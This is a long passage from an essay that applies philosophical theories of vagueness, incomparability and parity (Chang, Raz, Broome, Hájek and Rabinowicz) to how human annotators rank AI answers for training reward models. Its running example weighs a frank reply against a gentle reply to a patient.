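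On this view, the rubric writer decides which answer is more helpful. There was no fact about that before she chose a weight of 0.6, so her choice can't be wrong. A weight outside the admissible range would be wrong, because annotators who followed it would no longer be judging helpfulness. For example, a rubric that gives completeness a weight of 0.9 ranks an answer scoring 9 for completeness and 1 for gentleness above an answer scoring 7 and 8, while every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 puts the gentler answer well ahead.

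Some choices within the range are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recommends judging a more precise definition by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much existing usage it preserves. It also warns that stipulating a meaning changes the subject. For example, someone asked whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him can declare that "decapitate" means "remove a head" and answer yes, but she has answered a new question that sounds like the old one. Similarly, labels made with the 0.6 rubric show which answer is more helpful according to that rubric, so people who reuse the dataset need to know the weight.

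The common complaint about supervaluationism is that it allows a general claim to be true when no instance of it is. On each sharpening, some version of A in the series is the first to beat B, so it is true that there is a first version to beat B. But it isn't true of any particular version that it is the first. Supervaluationists reply that they haven't admitted a sharp boundary, because that would require a particular version of which this is true.

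Epistemicists believe that vague words have sharp boundaries but that we can't know where they are. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the view, argues that people's use of a word fixes its boundary in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. On this view, the true weight might be 0.53, which would make A more helpful by 0.18. The rubric writer is trying to discover that weight, and she can fail. If she chooses 0.5, she wrongly records a tie. If she chooses 0.6, she ranks this pair correctly by luck but misranks any pair whose order reverses between 0.53 and 0.6. High agreement among annotators wouldn't reveal either error.

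Epistemicism has the advantage of keeping classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. But Mahtani raises the natural objection that people made up the word "tall" and never stipulated a boundary, so it is hard to see what could have put the boundary at 177.2 cm and not at 177.3. It is at least as hard to see what could have made 0.53 the correct weight for kindness to the sick.

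Degree theorists hold that a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. One simple way to assign the degree is to take the share of admissible weights at which A leads, which makes "A is more helpful than B" true to degree 0.5. The improvement of 0.3 raises this to about 0.62, and any improvement above 1.5 raises it to 1. A rubric that picks a winner rounds 0.5 up to 1 or down to 0, which is a larger error than rounding 0.95 up to 1.

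The exact figures are hard to justify. The 0.62 would change if weights near 0.5 deserved more credit than those near the ends of the range. Many degree theories also make a conjunction as true as its less true part, so "A is more helpful than B, and A is not more helpful than B" can come out half true, which seems too high for a contradiction. A developer also should not take degrees of truth directly from the votes, because they may partly reflect a habit of clicking the longer answer.

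A narrower dispute, which may matter more for labelling, is whether annotators who split over a borderline pair are all entitled to their answers. Égré thinks that vague meanings often leave room for permissible disagreement, because people can set the criteria and thresholds differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is stricter. It holds that someone who concedes that her ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" ought to suspend judgment rather than believe that it is seaworthy. If Égré is right, the votes for A and for B are both sound evidence of how people make "helpful" precise. On the stricter view, an annotator who sincerely picked a side claimed more than she knew, though one who was forced to choose did not.

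### A range without sharp ends

The example unrealistically gives the admissible weights exact limits. If 0.4 is admissible, it is hard to believe that the meaning of "helpful" rules out 0.399. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that the boundary of the borderline cases is also vague. To win on every sharpening, A needs an improvement of about 1.1 if the admissible weights run from 0.42 to 0.58, but about 1.9 if they run from 0.38 to 0.62. So if A is improved by 1.5, it may be a borderline case of definitely beating B.

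Mahtani presents higher-order vagueness as a problem for both supervaluationists and degree theorists, who deny that "tall" has one sharp boundary but seem to end up with two. For supervaluationists, one boundary separates the heights that count as tall on every sharpening of the word from the rest, and the other separates off the heights that count as tall on none. For degree theorists, the boundaries fall where the degree of truth drops below 1 and where it reaches 0. Epistemicists already accept sharp boundaries, so they have less to explain. Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion, and cite as evidence that people don't ordinarily discuss borderline borderline cases. Philosophers who think it is real reply that people also avoid repeating "know", as in "I know that I know", because the result is confusing, even though it makes sense.

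A team might try to avoid choosing a weight by marking a pair as undecided whenever its ranking depends on which admissible weight is used. But it would then have to stipulate the range of admissible weights. One team might choose 0.4 to 0.6 and another 0.35 to 0.65, and the ordinary use of "helpful" wouldn't prove either wrong. Stipulating a range is still a milder choice than fixing a single weight. The two teams would differ only over pairs whose ranking reverses near the ends of the range, and those pairs get the same ranking under almost all the admissible weights.

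### "Concise" and "harmless"

If two answers have the same content, the one with fewer words is more concise on any reasonable sharpening. When the content differs, it can be unclear which is more concise. Suppose one reply to the patient makes four points in 100 words and another makes seven in 150. The first is shorter, but the second uses fewer words per point, about 21 against 25. How much weight to give total length relative to words per point is unsettled, as is the weight on completeness.

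A rule to prefer the answer with fewer words removes the vagueness, but it also ranks "Ask your doctor" above both replies, whether or not that answer contains what the patient needs. Like the weight of 0.9, it gives a definite answer by reversing judgments that were already clear. An instruction to ignore greetings when judging length changes less, because it only settles cases that were unclear.

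"Harmless" fits the account less well, because much of the hesitation it causes doesn't come from vagueness. If an answer tells the patient that she can safely stop taking a drug, annotators may disagree because they don't know whether that is true, and a pharmacist could tell them. The guidelines also may not specify whether frightening her or refusing to answer counts as harm. Even with the facts and the guidelines settled, some vagueness probably remains. One answer might carry a small risk of serious injury and the other a near certainty of distress, and the meaning of "harmless" doesn't determine how many distressed readers are as bad as one injured reader.

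Sorting answers one at a time into harmless and harmful adds the problem of where to set the threshold. Égré observes that, in general, a classifier may output the probability that an item belongs to a class, but someone still has to choose the cut-off, partly based on the purpose of the decision.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) treats the related term "safety" as vague, and its main example also mixes several causes. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face-recognition system, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photos. Of the members the system falsely matched, 40% were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the system was unsafe for high-stakes uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommended for such a risky task.

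It is plausibly vague how high that threshold must be for the system to count as safe. But Dobbe and colleagues also describe a conflict over what "protection" covers, in which Amazon is thinking of its private contracts and the ACLU is thinking of vulnerable communities. These two readings are different enough for a team to list them and choose one, so the problem is closer to ambiguity, with a conflict of interests behind it. A more exact threshold would not settle whom the system is supposed to protect. (Dobbe and colleagues use "epistemicism" for the view that all values can be ranked, which is not its usual meaning.)

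## Incomparability and parity

If A and B are incomparable, and not just hard to rank because the criterion is vague, it is false that either is more helpful than the other and false that they are equally helpful.

In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) describes the assumption that two things are comparable only if one is better than, worse than or equally as good as the other. She calls this the Trichotomy Thesis. It is true of lengths, since any two sticks are either the same length or one is longer. Chang thinks part of the thesis's appeal comes from treating value as if it were an amount of something, like length.

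### Comparing in some respect

Two things can be ranked only in some respect. Mozart may have been better than Michelangelo at chess, spelling or creativity, but Chang argues that "Mozart is better" is incomplete. She calls the respect the covering consideration, and in labelling it is the criterion. It can simply be a list of what matters. "Good as a career" might just stand for pay, interest, colleagues and free time. The frank answer A is clearly more complete than the gentle answer B and clearly less gentle, so if the two are incomparable, they are incomparable with respect to helpfulness.

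Sometimes the criterion doesn't apply. No one can say whether the number five sounds more beautiful than a Mozart concerto, and Chang calls such pairs noncomparable. An annotator asked which of two invented bedtime stories is more factually accurate has a similar problem. She needs a different question or a "not applicable" button.

In the narrow sense, two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. The idea comes from Greek geometry. As Andersson and Herlitz recount, the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the diagonal of a square to its side. The diagonal is still obviously longer, and incommensurable values can be ranked too. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang points out that no unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each add to someone's life, but the achievement clearly adds more.

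So the lack of a common unit for completeness and gentleness doesn't show that A and B are incomparable. Kangyu Wang illustrates this with a shopper who has to rank three apples and four oranges against one apple and seven oranges. Whether she can do so depends on her preferences between the two bundles. That apples and oranges are different kinds of fruit doesn't settle it. (Usage varies. The philosopher Joseph Raz treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms, and others use "incommensurable" for every failure of the trichotomy.)

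### The small-improvement argument

According to Andersson and Herlitz, the most influential argument for incomparability uses a small improvement to rule out equality. Leonard Savage used a similar test in 1954 to tell preference from indifference, and Ronald de Sousa turned it into an argument for incomparability in 1974. Suppose A+ is the frank answer plus the number of a good patient helpline.

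1. Neither A nor B is more helpful than the other.
2. A+ is more helpful than A.
3. A+ is not more helpful than B.
4. Whatever is better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other.
5. So A and B are not equally helpful. If they were, A+ would be more helpful than B (by 2 and 4), which contradicts 3.
6. So A is not more helpful, B is not more helpful, and they are not equally helpful (by 1 and 5).

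If two sticks are exactly the same length, adding a millimetre to one makes it longer than the other. Likewise, if A were exactly as helpful as B, adding the helpline number to A should make it more helpful than B.

The change has to be big enough for the annotator to be sure that it is an improvement. In *Hard Choices*, someone who can't rank a lemon sorbet against an apple pie adds whipped cream to the pie, then more cream and some cinnamon if the first dollop makes too little difference. The change must also improve the answer in the relevant respect. Paying the annotator a dollar to pick A would make A more attractive to pick without making it more helpful. Adding another paragraph on side effects might make A worse, because a part that is good in itself can spoil the whole. Adding a helpline number seems safe, so few people would dispute premise 2 here.

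### Is the annotator merely ignorant?

Epistemicists about hard comparisons believe that one of the three relations always holds, even if nobody can tell which. Some believe this because they think vague words have hidden boundaries, but one can hold the view for other reasons. According to Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Donald Regan argues that a rational person would never be justified in asserting all of premises 1 to 3 and should say only that she is uncertain. For example, B may be more helpful than A by slightly more than a helpline number is worth. Premise 1 would then be false, but the annotator would hesitate in the same way.

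Chang replies with a case where ignorance seems impossible. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea but not than the coffee. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing. This reply works for an annotator who is asked which answer she likes more, but not for one who is asked which answer would help the patient more, because she can be wrong about that. Chang accepts that a sceptic could concede the taste cases and nothing else.

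She therefore adds a case about a university committee comparing the published work of two philosophers, Aye and Bea. The members read everything, gather opinions from around the world, argue at length and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one is ahead. An epistemicist then has to explain why careful people make the same mistake so regularly. The challenge is fair, but an epistemicist can partly answer it. The committee has good evidence that any gap is too small for its members to detect, and people easily mistake that for evidence that there is no gap. Annotators spend far less time on a pair, so they have weaker grounds than the committee for concluding that neither answer is better.

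The argument can also be made without judging any particular pair. It uses the same series, in which A gains one useful detail at a time, starting out much less helpful than B and ending up much more helpful. Suppose that a change of one or two details can never turn an answer that is less helpful than B into one that is more helpful. Then some version in the series must be neither more nor less helpful than B. That version can't be equally helpful either, because adding a detail would then make it more helpful than B and removing one would make it less helpful. Those two versions differ by only two details, so the assumption rules this out.

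An epistemicist will reject the supposition, because if completeness has an exact weight, a detail or two does make the difference at one point in the series, although nobody knows where. So this version of the argument will persuade only people who already doubt that there is an exact weight.

### Are the premises true or only indeterminate?

Under premises 1 and 3, certain comparisons are false. But if "more helpful" is vague, it may be neither true nor false that A is more helpful than B, and then the argument can't rely on these premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* attributes this objection to Johan Gustafsson, among others. *The small improvement argument* (2008), by Nicolas Espinoza, likewise concludes that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by vague comparatives.

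With the earlier weighted scores, the premises could mislead because each is true on some sharpening, but no sharpening makes both true. Premise 1 holds only if completeness has a weight of exactly 0.5, and premise 3 only if its weight is below about 0.48.

Chang replies that borderline cases feel different. People who are willing to call a man with thinning hair bald are also willing to call him not bald. But the committee is inclined to say that Aye is not better than Bea, and is not inclined to say that she is better. This contrast is hard to rely on. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, also believe that the trichotomy can fail, but they describe people in typical cases as feeling either no pull or a pull both ways. An annotator who keeps changing her mind about A and B could be facing either a vague criterion or incomparable answers.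 If the helpline number doesn't settle her choice, the small-improvement test gives her good reason not to record an exact tie, but it doesn't show which of the two problems she has.

### Could transitivity fail instead?

Premise 4 follows from the transitivity of "at least as good as", which means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Raleigh shows that someone who trusts completeness more than transitivity can accept premises 1 to 3 and reject premise 4. For this person, completeness implies that A and B are equally good, since neither is better. But A+ is better than A and not better than B, so premise 4 is false. The three judgments conflict with completeness and transitivity taken together, and the example doesn't show which to give up. Raleigh concludes that the small-improvement argument can persuade only people who already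 have independent reasons to prefer transitivity.

Philosophers often defend transitivity with a money pump. Suppose someone regards A and B as equal, and A+ and B as equal, but prefers A+ to A. She might swap A+ for B, swap B for A, and then pay to get A+ back, which leaves her where she started but with less money. People who accept incomparability face a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who may choose either of two incomparable careers. She makes a series of permissible switches, from a musical career to a legal one and then to a slightly worse musical career, and pays to return to the first. Both people need some reason to stop switching, so the money pump alone doesn't favour giving up completeness over giving up transitivity.

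A better defence of premise 4 rests on the meaning of "equally good". If A and B were exactly as helpful as each other, it would be very odd for A+ to be more helpful than one but not the other. Hájek and Rabinowicz argue similarly that if preferring something means favouring it more, the transitivity of preference follows from the meaning of "more".

Raleigh cites an experiment by Messerli and Reuter (2016) suggesting that a significant majority of people would violate transitivity in hard cases. Perhaps some of them call two options equal when they only mean that they can't choose. Annotators might likewise press a tie button because they can't choose between two answers, not because they judge them equally good.

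Rejecting transitivity wouldn't solve the problem for reward models, because numerical scores require transitivity as well as completeness. If r(A) = r(B) and r(A+) > r(A), then r(A+) > r(B), so no assignment of one score per answer can represent all three of the annotator's judgments.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl object to the conclusion. They argue that in natural languages, if two things are each F to some extent, one must be at least as F as the other. Hájek and Rabinowicz respond by imagining a society where people "stand higher" than their own descendants and nobody else, and have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. Neither of two people from unrelated families then stands higher, and they aren't equal either, though there is nothing vague about who descends from whom. The example shows that a comparative could leave two things unranked, but not that "more helpful" does.

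### Raz's incomparability and Chang's parity

Raz, who made the small-improvement argument well known in 1986, concludes from it that the options are incomparable. In his example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, and a slightly improved legal career still wouldn't be better than the musical one. She has good reasons for each, and either choice is justified. If he is right, and the argument also holds for the two answers, then "A is more helpful", "B is more helpful" and "they are equally helpful" are all false labels, even if both answers are excellent.

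Raz also argues that refusing to compare some things is part of valuing them. In his example, someone who would consider payment for leaving her husband for a month lacks an attitude that this kind of companionship requires. Elizabeth Anderson argues that a comparison with no practical point has no true answer, and gives the example of ranking every work of art by its aesthetic value. These arguments have little force in labelling, because ranking two replies to a patient doesn't betray anyone and developers need the ranking to train the model. Chang similarly replies that people sometimes need to make the comparisons Anderson considers pointless.

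Chang accepts that the trichotomy fails but thinks it is a mistake to infer incomparability. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would call two equally good things incomparable, because she had overlooked a relation. Chang thinks Raz has overlooked a fourth relation, parity. Two things are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. According to Andersson and Herlitz, Chang describes the difference between them as having a size but no direction, whereas the difference between equally good things is zero.

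Chang's chaining argument is meant to show that things can be comparable even when the trichotomy fails. She imagines a series of ever less creative sculptors, from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi, who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Similarly, one can remove details from answer A until only the name of the illness is left. That version is clearly less helpful than B, so the two are comparable. Chang's principle is that when two things are very different, a small change in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If she is right, A stays comparable with B as the details are restored one by one, so the full answer is comparable with B too. The small-improvement argument has already ruled out better, worse and equally good, so some fourth relation must hold between A and B.

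The argument depends heavily on this principle, which Chang applies only where people can weigh one respect against another. It can fail if they compare by a rule instead. Suppose a team ranks one answer above another only if it scores at least as high on both completeness and gentleness, and higher on one of them. B scores 5 for completeness and 7 for gentleness. A version of A that scores 5 and 4 ranks below B, but raising its completeness to 5.1 makes the two incomparable. In the patient's case, people can plausibly weigh the two respects against each other, since doctors regularly have to balance frankness against kindness.

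A series of small changes can also introduce a new consideration. In Chang's example, a lawyer's salary rises from $82,000 to $515,600 and at some point puts her in the upper class. Removing warnings from A might similarly turn an incomplete answer into a misleading one. But Chang needs only one series that introduces no new consideration, and it would be surprising if there were none.

A more serious worry is that the argument looks like the sorites paradox, with "comparable" in place of "tall". If "comparable" is vague, no single detail will seem able to make A and B incomparable, even if enough details together do. Chang suggests that "comparable" is not vague because it has no degrees, though she concedes this may not be decisive. Boot, Elson and Andersson have each published objections to the chaining argument.

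Parity and incomparability would look much the same in annotation data, because in either case the annotator can't truthfully choose A, B or "equal", and the helpline number may not change that. Chang thinks they differ in whether a choice can be justified, because justification requires some positive relation between the options, which parity provides and incomparability does not. Others, including the economist Amartya Sen, think a choice is justified as long as no available option is better. A labelling team can avoid this dispute by labelling the button "neither is better, and they are not equal", which fits both views. Chang would reject the label "cannot be compared" for a pair on a par.

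### When either preference is permissible

Hájek and Rabinowicz explain failures of the trichotomy in terms of what people ought to prefer. They call a preference ordering permissible unless people ought not to have it. A is better than B if every permissible ordering ranks A higher, and the two are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them equally. If permissible orderings rank A and B differently, Hájek and Rabinowicz call the pair "incommensurable", while this section has called such pairs "incomparable". They reserve "incomparable" for pairs that no permissible ordering ranks, and they are unsure whether two things of the same kind can ever be incomparable in this sense.

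On this view, the orderings differ because nothing determines how much weight each respect should get relative to the others. One person may care more about knowing what lies ahead and another about not being overwhelmed, without either making a mistake. Both should prefer A+ to A, since it is the same answer with a useful addition. But the second person may still prefer B to A+, so the small improvement doesn't settle whether A+ or B is better.

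An annotator who picks A and one who picks B can therefore both be right if the labelling question is "Which do you prefer?" If the question is "Which is more helpful?", both are wrong, because neither answer ranks higher on every permissible ordering.

The model also allows for degrees of comparability. Hájek and Rabinowicz think that Einstein and Bach can't be ranked as geniuses. Einstein is somewhat easier to compare with Chopin, and easier still with Schumann, and he was clearly a greater genius than Salieri. They call one thing almost better than another if nearly all permissible orderings favour it, and note that people can easily mistake this for being better. Someone who agrees with Raz could use this to explain the appeal of the chaining argument. The first detail that breaks the agreement among the orderings only changes A from worse than B to almost worse than B, so the change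 is easy to miss.

"Almost better" is not transitive. Hájek and Rabinowicz prove this with an example about populations, which also works for answers to the patient. Suppose that answer W is short and very gentle, and that X, Y and Z each add a lot of detail to the previous answer but are slightly blunter. Everyone agrees that extra detail is worth a little bluntness until the tone becomes too harsh, and that no amount of detail makes up for a tone that is too harsh. The tone becomes too harsh at a different point in each of three permissible orderings.

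| Rank | Too harsh from Z | Too harsh from Y | Too harsh from X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Y | X | W |
| 2nd | X | W | Z |
| 3rd | W | Z | Y |
| 4th | Z | Y | X |

X ranks above W in two of the three orderings, Y above X in two, and Z above Y in two, but W ranks above Z in all three. If two-thirds counts as "nearly all", each answer is almost better than the one before, but the last is worse than the first. The same can happen under a stricter standard if the series is longer. With 101 answers and 100 orderings, each answer can rank above its predecessor in 99 orderings while the first ranks above the last in all 100.

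Suppose that a third of annotators hold each of the three orderings and that they vote equally often on every pair. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their votes will rank the answers by total wins, which gives W, X, Y, Z, although two-thirds of annotators prefer X to W, Y to X and Z to Y.

Real votes don't show which orderings are permissible. Habits like clicking the longer answer affect the votes, and the sample may not include anyone who holds a given permissible ordering. So a 60–40 vote for A doesn't mean that 60% of permissible orderings rank A higher. The degrees also don't provide independent evidence about value, because Hájek and Rabinowicz give some orderings more weight than others and choose the weights to fit value judgments they already accept.

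The model was developed for a puzzle about whether a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the model a step forward that may help with many paradoxes, but argue that using it to avoid the conclusion that the huge population could be better has serious drawbacks.

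### Ordinary pairs

A choice can be tragic even if its options are comparable, although the best-known examples of incomparability are terrible choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to decide between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Sophie's options may be equally bad, which would make them comparable. People can also regret giving up an option they know was worse, as someone who prefers vanilla ice cream may still miss the chocolate.

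The small-improvement argument requires only options that are good in different ways, with no fixed way to trade one kind of good off against another. Andersson and Herlitz think the argument can arise in any comparison with more than one dimension. Wang's example is a choice between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Many pairs of AI outputs present the same kind of choice. One summary of a meeting may be shorter while another records who objected, or one program may be easier to read while another runs faster. Outputs can also differ in this way in length and format, which Zhang and colleagues found were behind much of the disagreement between annotators.

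Many such pairs can still be ranked. Chang observes that a very poor example of one kind of thing is almost always worse than a superb example of another. A frank answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug is less helpful than a gentle one that gets everything right. The argument is also less convincing when two answers are good in the same way. Two replies from the same model with the same structure and tone may be almost equal, in which case including a helpline number in one should make it the better reply. But Hájek and Rabinowicz suspect that clear cases of "better" are rarer than people think, because it is easy to overlook the few permissible orderings that rank the pair differently.

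## Whether apparent incomparability is only vagueness

The small-improvement test can't distinguish a vague criterion from incomparable answers. John Broome explains this by arguing that every apparent case of incomparability is a case of vagueness. If he is right, a labelling team never encounters incomparable answers, only pairs that "more helpful" is too vague to rank. Ruth Chang rejects this view, but she acknowledges in her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection that most philosophers who write about hard comparisons favour some version of it.

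### Broome's collapsing argument

Among the versions of A that all score 4 for gentleness, those that score below 7 for completeness are less helpful than B, and those that score above 9.5 are more helpful. Someone who believes in incomparability can say that every version in between is incomparable with B. Broome would say that it is only indeterminate how those versions compare with B.

His argument starts from the edges of the middle zone. It is hard to believe that one more detail about side effects could turn a version that is incomparable with B into one that is more helpful than B. So a believer in incomparability will probably want to say that the zone has vague edges. Broome argues that she can't, because of what he calls the collapsing principle. Luke Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, quotes Broome's wording, which covers every comparative. Applied to helpfulness,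 it becomes:

For any x and y, if it is false that y is more helpful than x, but not false that x is more helpful than y, then it is true that x is more helpful than y.

A claim is "not false" here if it is either true or indeterminate. The principle has some appeal. If y can't be ahead of x but x might be ahead of y, then x has the better standing with respect to helpfulness, and it is puzzling how x could have the better standing without being more helpful. The argument then runs as follows:

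1. Suppose the zone of incomparability has a vague upper edge, and take a version of A on that edge. It is indeterminate whether this version is incomparable with B or more helpful than B.
2. B is not more helpful in either case, so it is false that B is more helpful than this version.
3. It is indeterminate, and therefore not false, that this version is more helpful than B.
4. By the collapsing principle, it is true that this version is more helpful than B.
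5. So the version is not on a vague edge after all, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning works at the lower edge, with B and the version of A swapped. The zone must therefore either have exact edges or contain only vague comparisons and no incomparable versions. Vagueness throughout is consistent with the principle because in the middle of the zone it isn't false that B is more helpful, so step 2 fails.

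Elson's example compares a philosophy job with a range of banking jobs that pay between $10,000 and $1 million a year. If some of the banking jobs are incomparable with the philosophy job and the range of incomparable salaries has exact boundaries, there is a precise salary at which banking becomes better. Broome finds that implausible and concludes that apparent incomparability is vagueness.

Chang objects that a suitable series of small changes may not always exist, because a small change can bring in a new consideration or spoil the whole. But the patient's case seems to allow such a series, and Chang's own chaining argument for parity also depends on one.

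### Counterexamples to the principle

Erik Carlson's best-known counterexample, as Elson describes it, compares two philosophers, Alf and Beth. They are evenly matched except that Alf is slightly better at rhetoric, and the concept of a good philosopher leaves it indeterminate whether rhetoric counts. It is false that Beth is the better philosopher, since Alf is at least as good as her in every respect. The principle therefore implies that Alf is better, but whether he is better is indeterminate. Pairs like this are easy to find in labelling. Two replies to the patient might be identical except that one ends by wishing her well, and the meaning of "helpful" may not settle whether good wishes count.

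Broome replied that the collapsing principle rules out this sort of indeterminacy, and that Carlson had only assumed it was possible. The reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who are more confident of the principle than of the example. Constantinescu's *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (2011) offers another defence, which according to Elson restricts the principle to comparisons where it is settled which properties count. The restricted principle would still apply to A and B, because completeness and gentleness both clearly contribute to helpfulness and only their weights are unsettled.

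Elson's own counterexample avoids both defences. He prefers to holiday in large countries, but he doesn't care which of two large countries is larger, or which of two small ones. Suppose Ireland, France and China are equally attractive apart from their size. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. It is false that Ireland is better than France, and indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland. By the principle, France is better, so it must be large. But the same reasoning about France and China shows that China is better, so France must not be large. The principle therefore leads to a contradiction if France is borderline large. Elson concludes that the principle is false if there are borderline cases and has nothing to apply to if there are none.

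Broome reports that Johan Gustafsson rejects this counterexample, apparently because something can be definitely "more F" without being definitely F. Andorra is definitely larger than Monaco, for instance, but it isn't definitely large. Broome thinks Elson can answer this. If France were only borderline large, it would not be large on some admissible sharpening of "large", and on that sharpening it would tie with Ireland. It therefore wouldn't be definitely better than Ireland, as the principle requires. (Gustafsson rejects the principle anyway, and has a counterexample of his own.)

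Broome now accepts that Elson has refuted the principle as a universal truth. He still finds it attractive and thinks it may hold in common cases, because Elson's example depends on a contrived preference in which a country's size matters only by being above or below a threshold. But a labelling rubric can easily have this structure. A checklist may award a point if the answer "explains the likely complications", and an answer that mentions them in half a sentence may be a borderline pass. If three answers are otherwise equal, but one passes, one is borderline and one fails, they are related in the same way as China, France and Ireland. The principle is therefore least reliable for pass-or-fail criteria. These cases don't support incomparability, however, because, as Broome points out, Elson's example contains no two countries for which it is definitely true that neither is better and they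 are not equal.

A weaker principle would avoid the contradiction. Under it, if y can't be ahead of x but x might be ahead of y, we can conclude only that x is definitely either ahead or level. Carlson's *Vagueness, Incomparability, and the Collapsing Principle* (2013) and later Herlitz and Andersson (2018) showed that this version is consistent with Elson's example and still excludes incomparability with vague edges. Herlitz and Andersson defend it, but Broome and Carlson see no independent reason to believe it.

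Their doubt is justified. The weaker principle follows if every sharpening of "more helpful" ranks every pair of answers, because an answer that isn't less helpful than another on any sharpening must then be at least as helpful on all of them. But the principle doesn't follow if some sharpenings leave answers unranked. Accepting it therefore comes close to assuming that nothing is incomparable, which Broome's argument was supposed to prove.

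### Incomparability with sharp or vague edges

A believer in incomparability could accept that the zone has exact edges. This is easiest for an epistemicist, who thinks vague words have hidden boundaries. On that view every claim is either true or false, so the collapsing principle becomes trivial, as Elson notes. An epistemicist can consistently say that versions of A between 7 and 9.5 are incomparable with B and that nobody can find the cut-offs. But she then has less reason to believe in incomparability, since a hidden exact weight for completeness would explain the annotators' hesitation just as well.

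She could also keep the vague edges and reject the collapsing principle. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz, 2009) shows how to add vagueness to a formal model that allows several kinds of incomparability. We can adapt this to the patient's case by using the previous section's idea that one answer is better only if every permissible weighting of the considerations favours it. Suppose it is vague which weights are permissible, so the range might run from 0.42 to 0.58 or from 0.38 to 0.62.

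The version of A that scores 9.5 for completeness leads B by (9.5 − 2)w − 3 = 7.5w − 3. This is positive at every weight in the narrower range but negative at a weight of 0.38, so it is indeterminate whether this version is more helpful than B or incomparable with it. Versions that score between about 7.2 and 9.1 for completeness are incomparable with B on either range. The model therefore has a definite zone of incomparability with a vague border on each side, and it is consistent even though it violates the collapsing principle.

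So vagueness and incomparability can coexist, at least in a formal model. To rule out incomparability between answers, Broome needs a reason to think that "more helpful" doesn't work as the model describes, and the collapsing principle is now too doubtful to be that reason.

### The same weights, read in two ways

A simpler argument for vagueness is that it may be enough to explain hard comparisons. Nearly everyone agrees that comparatives such as "better" are vague, so anyone who adds incomparability should identify something that vagueness doesn't explain. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues that vagueness can account for most of the puzzling features of hard comparisons, and he doesn't rely on the collapsing principle. Chang describes one of his grounds as the difficulty of deciding how to trade the parts of a complex value against each other. She replies that this difficulty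 is an ordinary part of moral thought. People with rival theories of justice disagree about what is just, and they aren't merely proposing different ways to make the word precise.

The weighted scores fit both views, so they can't settle the dispute. The weights from 0.4 to 0.6 could represent either admissible meanings of "helpful" or reasonable priorities for someone who understands the word perfectly.

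| Result of the calculation | If the weights are meanings | If the weights are permissible priorities |
|---|---|---|
| A leads at every weight | It is true that A is more helpful | A is more helpful |
| A and B are level at every weight | It is true that they are equally helpful | They are equally helpful |
| A leads at some weights and B at others | It is neither true nor false that A is more helpful | It is false that either is more helpful and false that they are equally helpful |

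The vagueness and incomparability readings give the same verdict whenever all weights in the range rank the answers the same way. Both also explain why adding a helpline number can improve A without putting it ahead of B. They differ only when the rankings differ, and then only over what the weights represent, so a more accurate estimate of the range wouldn't show which reading is right.

This also weakens another of Broome's arguments, which is that the case for one option seems to grow gradually through the middle zone. Vagueness can explain this, since a more complete version of A leads B on more of the sharpenings. With weights evenly spread from 0.4 to 0.6, A leads at about 27% of them when its completeness is 7.5, at 50% when it is 8 and at about 86% when it is 9. Broome says that if all these versions are incomparable with B, they seem to have exactly the same standing relative to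 B. But the percentages are the same if the weights are permissible priorities, and Hájek and Rabinowicz base their degrees of comparability on such percentages. Broome accepts that, with more theory, something other than vagueness could explain the gradation, so his argument gives his view a small advantage in simplicity.

### Chang's argument from resolution

Chang thinks vagueness doesn't explain what happens when someone tries to resolve a hard comparison by stipulation. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, people can settle the question by agreeing to count him as bald. But if someone can't decide whether investment banking or interior design would be the better career, stipulating that banking is better doesn't tell her how the careers compare. Chang calls this leftover question "resolutional remainder". She makes the same point in *Hard Choices*, where she says that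 if it were indeterminate what to do, an arbitrary decision would always be rational, and the choice would no longer be hard.

She accepts that evaluative words can be vague. Enough drops of perfume would stop a pile of excrement from smelling disgusting, and it is arbitrary where someone draws the line. But she thinks drawing a line among very similar things is different from comparing things that are good in different ways. In her view, the difference doesn't depend on the stakes. If a teacher stipulates that one child's finger painting is more beautiful than another's, how the paintings compare is still an open question, even if nobody minds. Nor does the difference depend on feeling uneasy, because someone can make the stipulation confidently and still not settle the question.

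Suppose the team in the patient's case stipulates that completeness has a weight of 0.6. A then scores higher, so it is the more helpful answer according to the rubric. The team can still ask which answer would serve a frightened patient better, and whether completeness deserves that weight. Chang would say that these questions are about the original comparison, which the stipulation didn't settle.

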